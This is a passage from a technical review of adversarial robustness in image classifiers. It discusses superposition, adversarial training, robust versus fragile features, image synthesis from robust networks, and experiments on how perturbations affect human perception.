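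Stevinson's group thinks attacks transfer between networks because correlations in the data lead the networks to arrange their features similarly. Interference between two features does the most harm when they are often active together, so training should push such features towards perpendicular directions. The group trained networks from different random seeds on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the seeds produced different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs from two classes always appeared in pairs, the arrangements were more alike, and 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, the data determined the arrangement almost completely, and 98% transferred. In networks with six classes and two dimensions, the similarity between the class overlaps of different seeds was 0.18 for the independent data,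 0.47 for the paired data and 0.92 for the ring.

### Vision transformers

To test the account on photographs, the researchers trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets, with a narrow linear layer of $m$ units just before the class scores. For each successful attack, which changed the predicted class from $s$ to $t$, they computed two numbers for every class $c$. The first is how far the perturbation pushes the score for $c$, estimated from the gradients at the pixels. The second is $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, which depends only on the readout weights. They then correlated the two sets of numbers, leaving out the values for $s$ and $t$ because those would match automatically.

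The average correlation was 0.89 with 2 units for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, 0.59 with 5 units and 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend, with the correlation falling from 0.80 to 0.33 while clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%.

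Part of this trend follows from the geometry. All the class scores are projections of the same vector $h$, so the two lists match whenever the attack moves $h$ along $w_t - w_s$. An attack has to move $h$ at least roughly in that direction to succeed, and in two dimensions there are few other directions available. With ten dimensions, $h$ can also move in many more directions perpendicular to $w_t - w_s$, which lowers the correlation even if the attack is just as effective.

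The CIFAR-10 accuracy figures under a PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 are harder to reconcile with a large role for overlap between the classes.

| Units in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that a lack of capacity does not explain the vulnerability, since accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions rose with the width of the layer while accuracy under attack barely changed. But the average overlap between class directions fell from about 0.61 to 0.12 over the same range of widths. If that overlap were the main weakness, accuracy under attack should have risen considerably, yet as a share of clean accuracy it fell from 20% to 15%. The attacks probably succeeded by some other route,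 which could include superposition in the earlier layers.

The group also trained transformers without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So a network can behave as if it had a bottleneck without a built-in one. However, this experiment measured the structure of the attacks, not how often they succeeded.

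Networks trained from different seeds had similar overlaps between classes, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.99. The pattern resembled everyday similarity, with similar classes such as "cat" and "dog" closer together. It disappeared in a fine-tuned network that had already learned from 14 million other images. That network classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class directions were evenly spaced, in an order that varied from seed to seed. If shared geometry explains why attacks transfer, they should transfer less well between networks like these, which would be a useful test.

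### The features that adversarial training drops

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition but did not establish how. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that the network drops its non-robust features and so has fewer to represent. He used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and counted a feature as dropped if its weight vector was shorter than 0.01. At the four sparsity levels he studied, from 0.78 to 0.90, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones.

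To identify the dropped features, he built data with robust and non-robust features chosen in advance. He multiplied 30 random features by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is perfect, but the chosen amplitudes nearly guarantee it. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length. At a sparsity of 0.90, about three of the 30 strong features are active at a time, with values near 5.7, so an input has a length of roughly 9 and the budget is about 0.9. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could erase it or replace it with a false value several times its size. An active strong feature is always at least 5.4 and would lose at most a sixth of its value. Dropping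 the weak features also adds little to the loss. Because the loss is the squared error, losing a feature of amplitude 0.2 adds 1/900 as much as losing one of amplitude 6.0.

The experiment shows that a network trained against attacks stops representing features that are small compared with the attack budget. This mechanism is reasonable and resembles the rule from Balcan's group that a feature is non-robust if its class mean is below the budget. But the network only reconstructs its input, without labels, so no feature is useful or non-robust in the sense Ilyas and colleagues defined. In photographs, a fragile pattern may contribute a lot to the correct label, and dropping it would do more harm. Elimadi describes his version of the distinction as an approximation and reports that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio of the amplitudes.

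The robust network in this experiment still represents 30 features in 20 dimensions, so it became robust without giving up superposition. Elimadi's first experiment, with features of equal amplitude, suggests how this is possible. The features that the robust networks kept tended to form pairs pointing in opposite directions. A positive value of one feature in a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU then sets that reading to zero.

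### Objections to the toy-model evidence

The 2022 result is only a correlation, and the number of features a network represents could explain it instead of overlap. Representing more features gives an attacker more features to change, which alone could make the network more vulnerable. Varying the sparsity, as Gorton and Lewis did, doesn't separate the two explanations, because the number of represented features and their overlap rise together. Comparing 8 classes in 2 dimensions with 10 classes in 5 does separate them, and in that comparison overlap mattered far more than the number of features.

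A second objection is that the measure $\|W\|_F^2/m$ depends on the scale of the weights, which makes it unsuitable for most networks other than the toy model. In many ReLU networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant multiplies the measure by the square of that constant without changing the predicted class. The measure is sound for the toy model because that network uses the same matrix to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling the matrix would spoil the reconstruction.

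The third objection comes from experiments published in 2022, in which deep, narrow networks were harder to attack than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters and the same accuracy. The opposite should be true if narrow layers force more superposition and superposition causes vulnerability. Defenders of the superposition account reply that it doesn't imply more superposition in deep, narrow networks, because two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of neurons should have similar amounts. Critics answer that each neuron in a narrow layer must still carry more information for the layer to pass on the same information about an image.

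Which side is right depends on whether each layer has to carry all the features at once. A deep network can compute some features early, use them and discard them, so its narrow layers need not be more crowded. Depth also affects robustness in other ways, such as giving a perturbation more layers to grow through, and the comparison can't separate these effects. The 2022 finding is a reason to doubt that layer width predicts vulnerability, but it is weak evidence about overlap, which those experiments did not measure.

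Shi and colleagues reach a similarly limited conclusion in their September 2026 review. Controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but it is unresolved whether deep networks in general need superposition to be vulnerable, or how often superposition is the cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable.

The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues proves that a network can be vulnerable without overlapping features. Each weak coordinate has its own direction, but an attacker can still reverse their average because each is only faintly related to the label. In Stevinson's task, the data contain no such weakness because the input determines the label exactly. A network with enough dimensions resists every attack tried, and the vulnerability appears only when the layer is too narrow. Either the data or the representation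 alone can therefore make a network fragile.

### Combining the two explanations

In a real network, both causes could contribute to the same wrong answer. The data determine which faint patterns predict the label, and the arrangement of directions determines how far a change in each pattern moves each class score. Suppose the texture of a dog's nose predicts "dog", and its direction overlaps by chance with the one for "frog". An attacker can weaken real evidence for "dog" by removing the texture from a picture of a dog. Adding the texture to a picture of a truck raises the score for "dog" because the texture predicts that label, and also raises the score for "frog" because the directions overlap.

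The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't distinguish the two cases. Under superposition, a feature's reading is its own activation plus contributions from unrelated features. This closely resembles Goh's mixture of a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, and it counts as useful and non-robust for the same reason.

The relabelling experiments partly distinguish them. New networks trained on the perturbed pictures with their new labels classified clean photographs well above chance. If the attack had changed only the unrelated contributions, these networks would have learned nothing true about the target class. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations carry interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. This would help with clean photographs only if the interfering features also occur in real pictures of the target class. That is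 plausible where similar classes share features and have neighbouring directions, as "cat" and "dog" do.

The perturbation can also contain some of the target feature. In the $\ell_2$ example above, the attacker's best choice raised the target by 0.354, ten times as much as any other feature, which supplied half of the total effect. A new network trained on such inputs would receive weak but real evidence for the target class. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the target supplied only 0.05 of the total effect of 0.55, so a new network would have much less to learn from.

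Interference also complicates Crawford and colleagues' attempt to count adversarial bugs. Stevinson's transformers had similar class overlaps regardless of seed, so a perturbation that works purely by interference could affect a whole ensemble and be counted as a change of features instead of a bug.

Stevinson's task offers a way to separate the two, because one can compute the true label of every input. A researcher could attack a network that has a narrow layer, relabel the perturbed inputs with the classes that network predicts, and use them to train a second network with as many dimensions as classes. The second network would not need superposition, so its accuracy on clean inputs would measure how much the perturbations help a network learn the true classes when interference is the only known source of those perturbations.

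## Which features adversarial training keeps, and what this costs

Elimadi's toy networks only had to reconstruct their inputs, so they can't show how adversarial training trades off a feature's value for classification against its fragility. Ilyas and colleagues derived a formula for this tradeoff in a problem with two Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes.

### Two Gaussian classes

Inputs with label $y = \pm 1$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma_*$. The learner uses maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and covariance that make the training data most probable. It then classifies an input $x$ by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the coordinates are independent, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance.

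In an example with two coordinates, the first has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01. The second is the better predictor because its mean is three standard deviations from zero, while the first's is two. The classifier's weights are 2 and 30, and it is right on 99.98% of inputs. But an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 can move the second coordinate by five standard deviations, and accuracy falls to 28.6%.

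The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations, while the attacker's budget is in plain units. Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability to this mismatch. In a version where the attacker pays a price $C$ for the size of the perturbation, they calculate that the attack raises the loss by

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal. With $C = 200$, the increase is 3.01 in the example. If each coordinate had a variance of 0.505 instead, which gives the same total, it would be only 0.04.

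With robust training, the learned mean stays at $\mu$, but the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. The term $\frac{1}{\lambda}I$ adds the same variance to every coordinate, which hardly matters for a coordinate that already varies a lot but greatly reduces the weight of one that doesn't. In the example, the formula gives the following results.

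| Training budget | Learned variances | Angle between the gradient and $\mu$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.01 | 78° | 99.98% | 28.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.11 and 0.09 | 54° | 99.4% | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.46 and 0.31 | 27° | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 4.90 and 2.85 | 6° | 98.1% | 94.1% |

Adversarial training removes most of the weight on the fragile coordinate. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would have 97.7% accuracy on clean inputs and 93.3% under attack. The network trained with a budget of 0.5 does better on both because it still makes some use of the fragile coordinate. A training budget of 2 is more than this attack requires and lowers both accuracies slightly.

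The third column gives the direction of the classifier's gradient. For the standard classifier, this direction is almost perpendicular to the line between the two classes, so following it changes an input without making it look like a typical member of the other class. Robust training turns the gradient towards that line. Ilyas and colleagues prove this for the worst case, showing that the largest angle between the gradient and the line, over all choices of class means, is smaller for the robust classifier.

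The model simplifies the attack in two ways. The perturbation has to stay within the budget only on average, which in high dimensions is effectively the same as limiting each perturbation. The attack also makes each input less probable by pushing it away from its own class mean, rather than towards the other class. In the example, this makes little difference, since no linear classifier does noticeably better against a true $\ell_2$ attack of 0.5 than the one trained with that budget.

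### Cleaning the features a network already has

The Gaussian classifier has two given coordinates and can only change their weights, whereas a deep network also learns what its hidden units detect. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analysed a network with one hidden layer that learns its features from scratch. They assume that each input is a sparse combination of hidden features plus noise,

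$$x = Mz + \xi,$$

where the columns of $M$ are $d$ perpendicular directions and only about $k$ entries of $z$ differ from zero, with $k$ smaller than $\sqrt d$. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of $z$, with weights $w^*_j$ of similar magnitude.

A linear classifier would add up all $d$ directions, including those of the many absent features, so an attacker could change its answer by shifting every direction a little, with a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$. A network with ReLUs can ignore small values, so an attacker has to change the few features that are present, which takes a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt k$. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 27$, these lengths are 0.01 and 0.19, ignoring constants, while the input has a length of about 1.

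So a robust network exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that many hidden units end up with weights of the form

$$w_i \approx \Theta(1)\,M_j + \sum_{j' \ne j} \Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right) w^*_{j'} M_{j'},$$

where $\Theta$ hides constants. The first term is a single clean feature. The second, which they call a dense mixture, contains a trace of every other feature, each with a weight of about 0.0027 in the example. A clean input contains only 27 features, with mixed signs, so the mixture contributes about 0.0027 to the unit's value. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture contributes about 0.027, ten times as much, although it is a tenth as long as the input.

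The mixture forms because gradient descent moves the weights towards any direction that correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all the features correlates with it. Ordinary training would add the mixture even to a network that started with perfectly clean features. The feature directions are perpendicular and the result holds with unlimited examples, so neither superposition in the data nor a shortage of data can be the cause. The harmful direction is also the same for every network trained on this problem, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

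Clean inputs hardly activate the mixture, so ordinary training does not remove it, but adversarial examples activate it strongly. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training with a one-step attack makes the network resist nearly all perturbations within the allowed size, including those the one-step attack would not find. This training changes only a vanishing share of the weights. In their account, it purifies a small part of each existing feature rather than learning new robust features or discarding old ones.

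AlexNet and ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Most units' weights were similar before and after adversarial training, and both sets were very different from the random initial weights. Some similarity is expected, because adversarial training started from the trained standard network. The accuracies only partly fit the theory. The standard ResNet-34 had over 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained one had over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy. If adversarial training had only removed mixtures that clean images hardly activate, clean accuracy should have dropped by much less than 15 points.

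### Strong, rare features and weak, common ones

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) analyses a case where the non-robust features are separate from the robust ones and compete with them. Each image consists of patches. A few patches contain the class's robust feature $u_y$ (such as a cat's ears) at a high strength $\alpha$. The others contain its non-robust feature $v_y$ (such as a faint texture that a person would take for noise) at a low strength $\beta$. Either feature alone is enough to identify the class.

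The network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights to every patch. Early in training, its activation function is roughly cubic, and the weight on each feature grows at a rate proportional to the square of that weight times the sum of the feature's cubed strengths across patches. In the simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2, and 15 patches have a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sums are $2^3 = 8$ and $15 \times 1^3 = 15$, so the network learns the non-robust feature faster, though it is weaker, because it occurs more often.

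Because the growth rates depend on the square of each weight's current value, this small advantage becomes decisive. If both weights start equal and grow continuously at these rates, the robust weight has only about doubled by the time the non-robust one shoots up. The network can then classify the training images, so the loss approaches zero and learning nearly stops. Li and Li prove that a standard network trained this way has nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. Their attack removes $v_y$ from the weak patches and adds the non-robust feature of another class. The robust feature remains in the image, but its weight is too small to prevent the misclassification.

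Adversarial training begins the same way. But the attack is computed from the network's gradient, so it grows stronger as the network relies more on a feature. The simulation uses a budget of 1.2, which is enough to cancel a feature of strength 1. Once the non-robust weight is large enough, the attack erases that feature from the training images and its weight stops growing. A robust feature of strength 2 always keeps a strength of at least 0.8, or 40% of the original. Its weight's growth rate can fall to $0.4^3$, about 6% of the original rate, but never to zero, so the robust weight eventually overtakes the non-robust one. In the simulation, this happened at around epoch 150, and until then the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

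Li and Li looked for the same competition on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Using Ilyas and colleagues' method, they built non-robust and robust test images by matching the representations of standard and robust networks, respectively. They then tracked how well a new network classified each kind of image during training. With standard training, the network mostly learned to classify the non-robust images, while adversarial training favoured the robust ones. However, Crawford and colleagues found fragile features in datasets made by this method, so accuracy on the "robust" images does not measure robust features alone.

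The proof covers two-layer networks and one-step attacks, and Li and Li leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks to future work. A more basic limit is that the robust features in their data identify every image, so adversarial training doesn't reduce clean accuracy in their theory. The same is true of the feature purification theory. Both theories explain why ordinary training finds a fragile solution when a robust one is available. Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy when the robust features don't fully determine the label, as in the Gaussian example and the trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

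### Rebuilding and editing images

If adversarial training removes the features that invisible changes can alter, then changing the remaining features should visibly change the image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested this on ResNet-50 networks in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, using the matching procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to build the robust dataset and its control. As in those datasets, the image came to resemble its target when the network was robust, but usually still looked like the starting image when the network was standard.

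The reconstructions also worked for images of classes absent from the training data, so the robust representation retains a good deal of visible content that the classifier was never trained to label. The representation also changes smoothly enough for interpolation. Images reconstructed from points on the line between two representations were plausible intermediates, without the double exposure that averaging pixels produces.

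A loose match might reflect only where the search stopped, so the researchers also limited how far the picture could move from its starting image. A standard network's representation could come close to the target's within a small limit, but the robust network's could do so only when the limit was far larger than the one used in training. Adversarial training requires stable outputs only within that smaller training limit, so the effect extends well beyond what the training enforces.

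The group then studied single units of the representation layer by changing an image to make one unit as active as possible. In standard networks, this gave meaningless patterns or pictures close to the starting image. In robust networks, activating a given unit produced the same recognisable property from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also had it. Stopping the optimisation early adds the property to a photograph without destroying the rest. The group stopped when the chosen unit became more active than all the others, which added stripes or red limbs to pictures of animals.

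These comparisons are mostly made by eye, but the contrast doesn't depend on techniques that make the images look more natural. Earlier methods for visualising standard networks blur the image, shift it at random or restrict it to natural-looking pictures during the optimisation, so the result partly reflects those restrictions. Engstrom and colleagues used none of them, so the recognisable shapes must come from the network.

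### Synthesis with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated whole images the same way. For each class $y$, they fitted a Gaussian to the training images, drew a blurry starting picture $x_0$ from it, and ran targeted PGD towards the class:

$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y).$$

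This is an ordinary attack that is allowed to change the image by a large amount. It would add invisible noise if used against a standard network, but against a robust one it makes the object appear in the image.

Santurkar and colleagues compared their images with those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. On ImageNet, their images had a higher Inception Score (259.0 compared with 233.1), which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and they cover many classes. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical comparison of generated and real images in which lower is better, was much worse (36.0 compared with 7.4). They point out that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer to other classifiers, including the one used to calculate the Inception Score. The Fréchet Inception Distance is therefore the more informative result. On CIFAR-10,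 even their Inception Score was lower than BigGAN's.

The ImageNet classifier used to generate these pictures was only 45% accurate. Representing what a class looks like is evidently a different ability from telling a thousand classes apart, and adversarial training can preserve the first while weakening the second.

With small changes to the objective, the same method filled in missing parts of photographs, turned sketches into realistic pictures and sharpened low-resolution images. The gain in sharpening was small by the usual measure of pixel accuracy, 21.53 decibels compared with 21.30 for ordinary interpolation. To turn horses into zebras, the researchers trained a robust classifier to distinguish the two, then altered images of horses to raise its zebra score. With a classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, this changed the background instead of the animal, presumably because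 the classifier had learned to recognise zebras by their surroundings, which are a robust and visible feature but not part of the animal.

### Why the gradients look like objects

All these methods follow the gradient of a robust network with respect to the pixels. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned because they highlight parts of the image that a person would associate with the class, while a standard network's gradients look like noise. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a related change on CIFAR-10, where adversarial perturbations for a ResNet-34 looked more like parts of real images after adversarial training. In their theory, this happens because adversarial training removes the dense mixtures, so an attacker can change only the actual features.

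Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a geometric explanation. They assume that natural images lie near a surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along the surface turns one natural image into another, while moving off it produces something unlike any photograph. They prove that if a network is much less sensitive to movements off the surface than to movements along it, its gradient lies approximately along the surface. For example, if a network's score changes by 1 per unit of movement along the surface and by 3 per unit off it, the gradient points 72° away from the surface. If the score changes by only 0.2 per unit off the surface, the angle is 11°, and following the gradient changes the image much as one natural image differs from another.

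Srinivas and Bordt also show that an ideal classifier, which knows the true class probabilities, has this property, so a network could acquire it without adversarial training. They found it in networks made robust by three methods, including PGD training. To measure alignment without human judges, they compared each classifier's gradients with those of a generative model, which learns what natural images look like. Networks that were more robust off the surface generally had better-aligned gradients. The idea predates their work, as *MAGIC* (2022), which synthesises images with a slightly robust classifier, cites an earlier conjecture that adversarial training keeps gradients close to the surface of natural images.

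This explanation fits poorly with the claim that fragile features are real patterns in the data. If a faint texture distinguishes real cats from real dogs, then changing it is partly a movement along the surface, and making a model insensitive to movements off the surface would not stop it from using the texture. In the Gaussian example, robust training suppresses the second coordinate even though it separates the classes, because it varies little. Srinivas and Bordt's classification of robustness as weak, Bayes-aligned (close to that of the ideal classifier) or excessive can accommodate this. Excessive robustness would also suppress the model's response to changes along the surface, including some that help to identify the class, and so lower accuracy.

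Later work used aligned gradients in diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. A classifier's gradient can steer each step towards a chosen class, and *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images when that classifier is robust.

### Reusing robust networks for other tasks

If robust networks learn visible properties that their own labels don't require, those properties might help with new tasks. Transfer learning, which is unrelated to the transfer of attacks, means training a network on a large dataset and then adapting it to a different task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared standard and robust ImageNet networks on 12 classification tasks, object detection and instance segmentation (tracing the outline of each object). The robust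 networks consistently matched or outperformed the standard ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet.

The fragile features that adversarial training suppresses therefore seem more valuable for ImageNet than for other tasks. Li and colleagues similarly found that such features are much less useful under other kinds of training. But the comparison doesn't isolate these features, because adversarial training changes many other things about a network. Salman's group found that the effect also depends on the network's width and how robust it is.

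### The loss of clean accuracy

Robust networks are less accurate on average, but they get some images right that standard networks get wrong. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted these images, and those that only standard networks get right, among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The images in the table below were not attacked, and the budgets are those used in training.

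| Network and training budget | Standard accuracy | Robust model's clean accuracy | Only the standard model is right | Only the robust model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, $\ell_2$, 1 | 69.76% | 62.3% | 12.34% | 4.90% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 76.15% | 73.2% | 7.61% | 4.63% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$, 1 | 76.15% | 70.4% | 10.00% | 4.28% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$, 3 | 76.15% | 62.8% | 16.93% | 3.61% |
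| WideResNet-50-2, $\ell_2$, 1 | 78.48% | 73.4% | 9.40% | 4.33% |
| ViT-B/16, $\ell_\infty$, 1 | 81.07% | 73.3% | 10.93% | 3.14% |

The loss in accuracy is the difference between the last two columns. For the ResNet-50 with a budget of 1, the loss is 5.7 percentage points, but exactly one of the two networks is right on 14.3% of images. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 3 more than doubles the share of images that only the standard network gets right, while the share that only the robust network gets right falls slightly. Larger budgets mostly remove useful evidence, as in the Gaussian example.

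### Fragile features that mislead on ordinary photographs

Zhang and colleagues focus on the last column of the table, which shows the share of images that only the robust model classified correctly. With a training budget of 1, this was 4.3 to 5.0% across three convolutional architectures and both norms. They call these images jammed, and suggest that fragile features in the unaltered photographs mislead the standard network, while the robust one ignores them. In Ilyas's definition, a useful feature only has to agree with the label on average, so it will sometimes indicate the wrong class.

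Four experiments tested this on the standard ResNet-50. The first removed fine detail by discarding high spatial frequencies, the components of an image that change rapidly from pixel to pixel. The standard network's accuracy on jammed images, which is 0% by definition before filtering, rose to 31.8% at a moderate cut-off. At the same cut-off, its accuracy on images that both networks had classified correctly fell from 100% to 85.1%. Its accuracy depended much more on fine detail for images that only the standard network had classified correctly, falling to 23.7% at a stricter cut-off.

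The second experiment cropped the edges of each image and enlarged the rest back to full size. The standard network again recovered on some jammed images and lost accuracy on the images that only it had classified correctly. The recovery also appeared with six methods of resizing and when the researchers painted over a 2% border instead of cropping it, so it wasn't caused by the resizing.

In the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse content of an image that both networks had classified correctly. If the detail indicated the wrong class regardless of the image it was in, the network should often assign that class to the hybrid. It did so in only 0.17% of cases, whereas recombining a jammed image's own two parts preserved its wrong label 99.9% of the time. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it is aligned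 with the rest of the image, an effect they call spectral-spatial locking.

Finally, the researchers cropped the images by only 2% and checked again which ones were jammed. Of the 2,140 images that had been jammed before, 738 no longer were, but 873 others had become jammed. The researchers call this a paradox because individual cases are easy to break but their total number hardly changes.

### What disagreement between two networks can prove

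Any two imperfect networks classify some images differently, whatever features they use. If the errors of the standard and robust ResNet-50s were independent, the robust network would be right and the standard one wrong on about 17% of images. The actual figure is only 4.28%, so the size of the jammed set doesn't suggest anything unusual. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a second standard network trained from a different random seed, which would also be right on some images that the first gets wrong.

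The recovery after filtering or cropping has a similar problem. The standard network starts with 0% accuracy on jammed images because its errors define the set, so altering the images can't lower its accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 borderline images, and any trivial alteration gives the network a fresh 50% chance of being right on each. About 500 start out wrong, and about 250 of those become right after an alteration. Accuracy on this group rises from 0% to 50%, although the alteration removed nothing misleading. Accuracy on the 500 that started out right falls from 100% to 50%, which reproduces the drop in the other set.

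The same instability would produce the change in which images are jammed after a 2% crop. The number of jammed images equals the number the robust network gets right minus the number both networks get right. If a small crop barely changes those two totals, the number of jammed images stays about the same, even if many individual images enter or leave the set.

The grafting experiment doesn't depend on this selection effect, but a graft counts as a success only if the borrowed detail overrides the new image's own class. Both networks had already classified that image correctly, so the evidence for its own class is probably strong. A misleading feature that can change the prediction for a borderline photograph might raise the wrong class's score in every hybrid but almost never change the prediction. Measuring the change in that score would distinguish a weak feature from one that works only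 in its original place.

It is also uncertain whether the cause is a feature of the data at all. The intersection of different architectures' jammed sets was typically less than 15% of their union, compared with about 2% for two random sets of the same size. Some photographs therefore seem to be harder for standard networks in general, but most of the errors are specific to one network or one pair of networks, so they look more like Crawford's bugs than shared non-robust features.

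A suitable control would replace the robust network with a second standard network of the same clean accuracy, 70.4%, and repeat the filtering and cropping on the images that only this second network gets right. If the first network also recovered on 31.8% of those, robustness would not be needed to explain its recovery on the jammed images. If it recovered on far fewer, the difference would measure how often fragile features cause its errors.

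## Which feature changes people can see

A perturbation budget is meant to exclude changes that would matter to a person, so results about fragile features depend on the assumption that changes within the budget don't matter to people. Experiments with human observers test this assumption and let us sort feature changes by whether they alter the network's classification of an image and whether they alter a person's.

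| | People see the same thing in both inputs | People see something different |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects the same thing | Perceptually robust feature: the panda's round ears | Excessive invariance: someone redraws a 3 as an 8, and the network still reads a 3 |
| The network detects something different | Perceptually adversarial feature: the panda's fur | Changed content: a horse becomes a deer, and the network's label changes too |

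It is harder to measure what a person sees than what a network detects. Some experimenters ask people to name the object, some ask which of two pictures looks more like a cat, and others ask whether the picture has been altered. A person may name the object correctly, notice odd speckles on it, and still lean slightly towards the attacker's class when forced to choose. The table is based on the name people give the object, so it leaves out effects that appear only in the other measures.

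### Perturbations that change only the network's answer

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used PGD to attack standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 and tested the resulting pictures on 119 people. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

The researchers concentrated on $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 30, on images of 224 by 224 pixels. They chose this limit because random noise of that length hardly changes people's answers. It is a large budget. Two ImageNet photographs of this size are typically about 130 apart, and a perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 20 levels in 255.

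Perturbations made with the standard network had almost no effect on people anywhere in this range, although much smaller ones changed the answers of a second standard network. Targeting a particular category did not make people choose it more often. The features the attack changed were therefore perceptually adversarial, at least for people who had a fifth of a second to look.

### Slight influences on people

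A perturbation might still influence people without changing the name they give the object. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues designed an attack to make this as likely as possible. The perturbation had to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. It could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels out of 255 (an $\ell_\infty$ bound), which is enough for people to notice.

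The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut short further visual processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed two test networks' classifications on fewer than 1.5% of images. For those networks, it left the picture's robust and fragile features largely intact.

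Most participants made more mistakes on the attacked pictures. The supplement to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* gives separate counts for three pairs of classes. Across all three pairs, 69 of 91 sets of answers were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 61 of 91 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on flipped ones.

A perturbation could cause mistakes simply by making the picture less clear. To test this, the researchers asked people to choose between two classes when neither was correct. For example, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a budget of 40 levels, and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the attacker's class more than half the time. A loss of clarity alone would not explain this preference.

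*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports how large the effect is when people view pictures briefly. Its first experiment has the same perturbation budget and numbers of participants as the 2018 study, and the two papers share several authors, so it probably uses the same data and is not a replication. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for attacked pictures than for flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.66).

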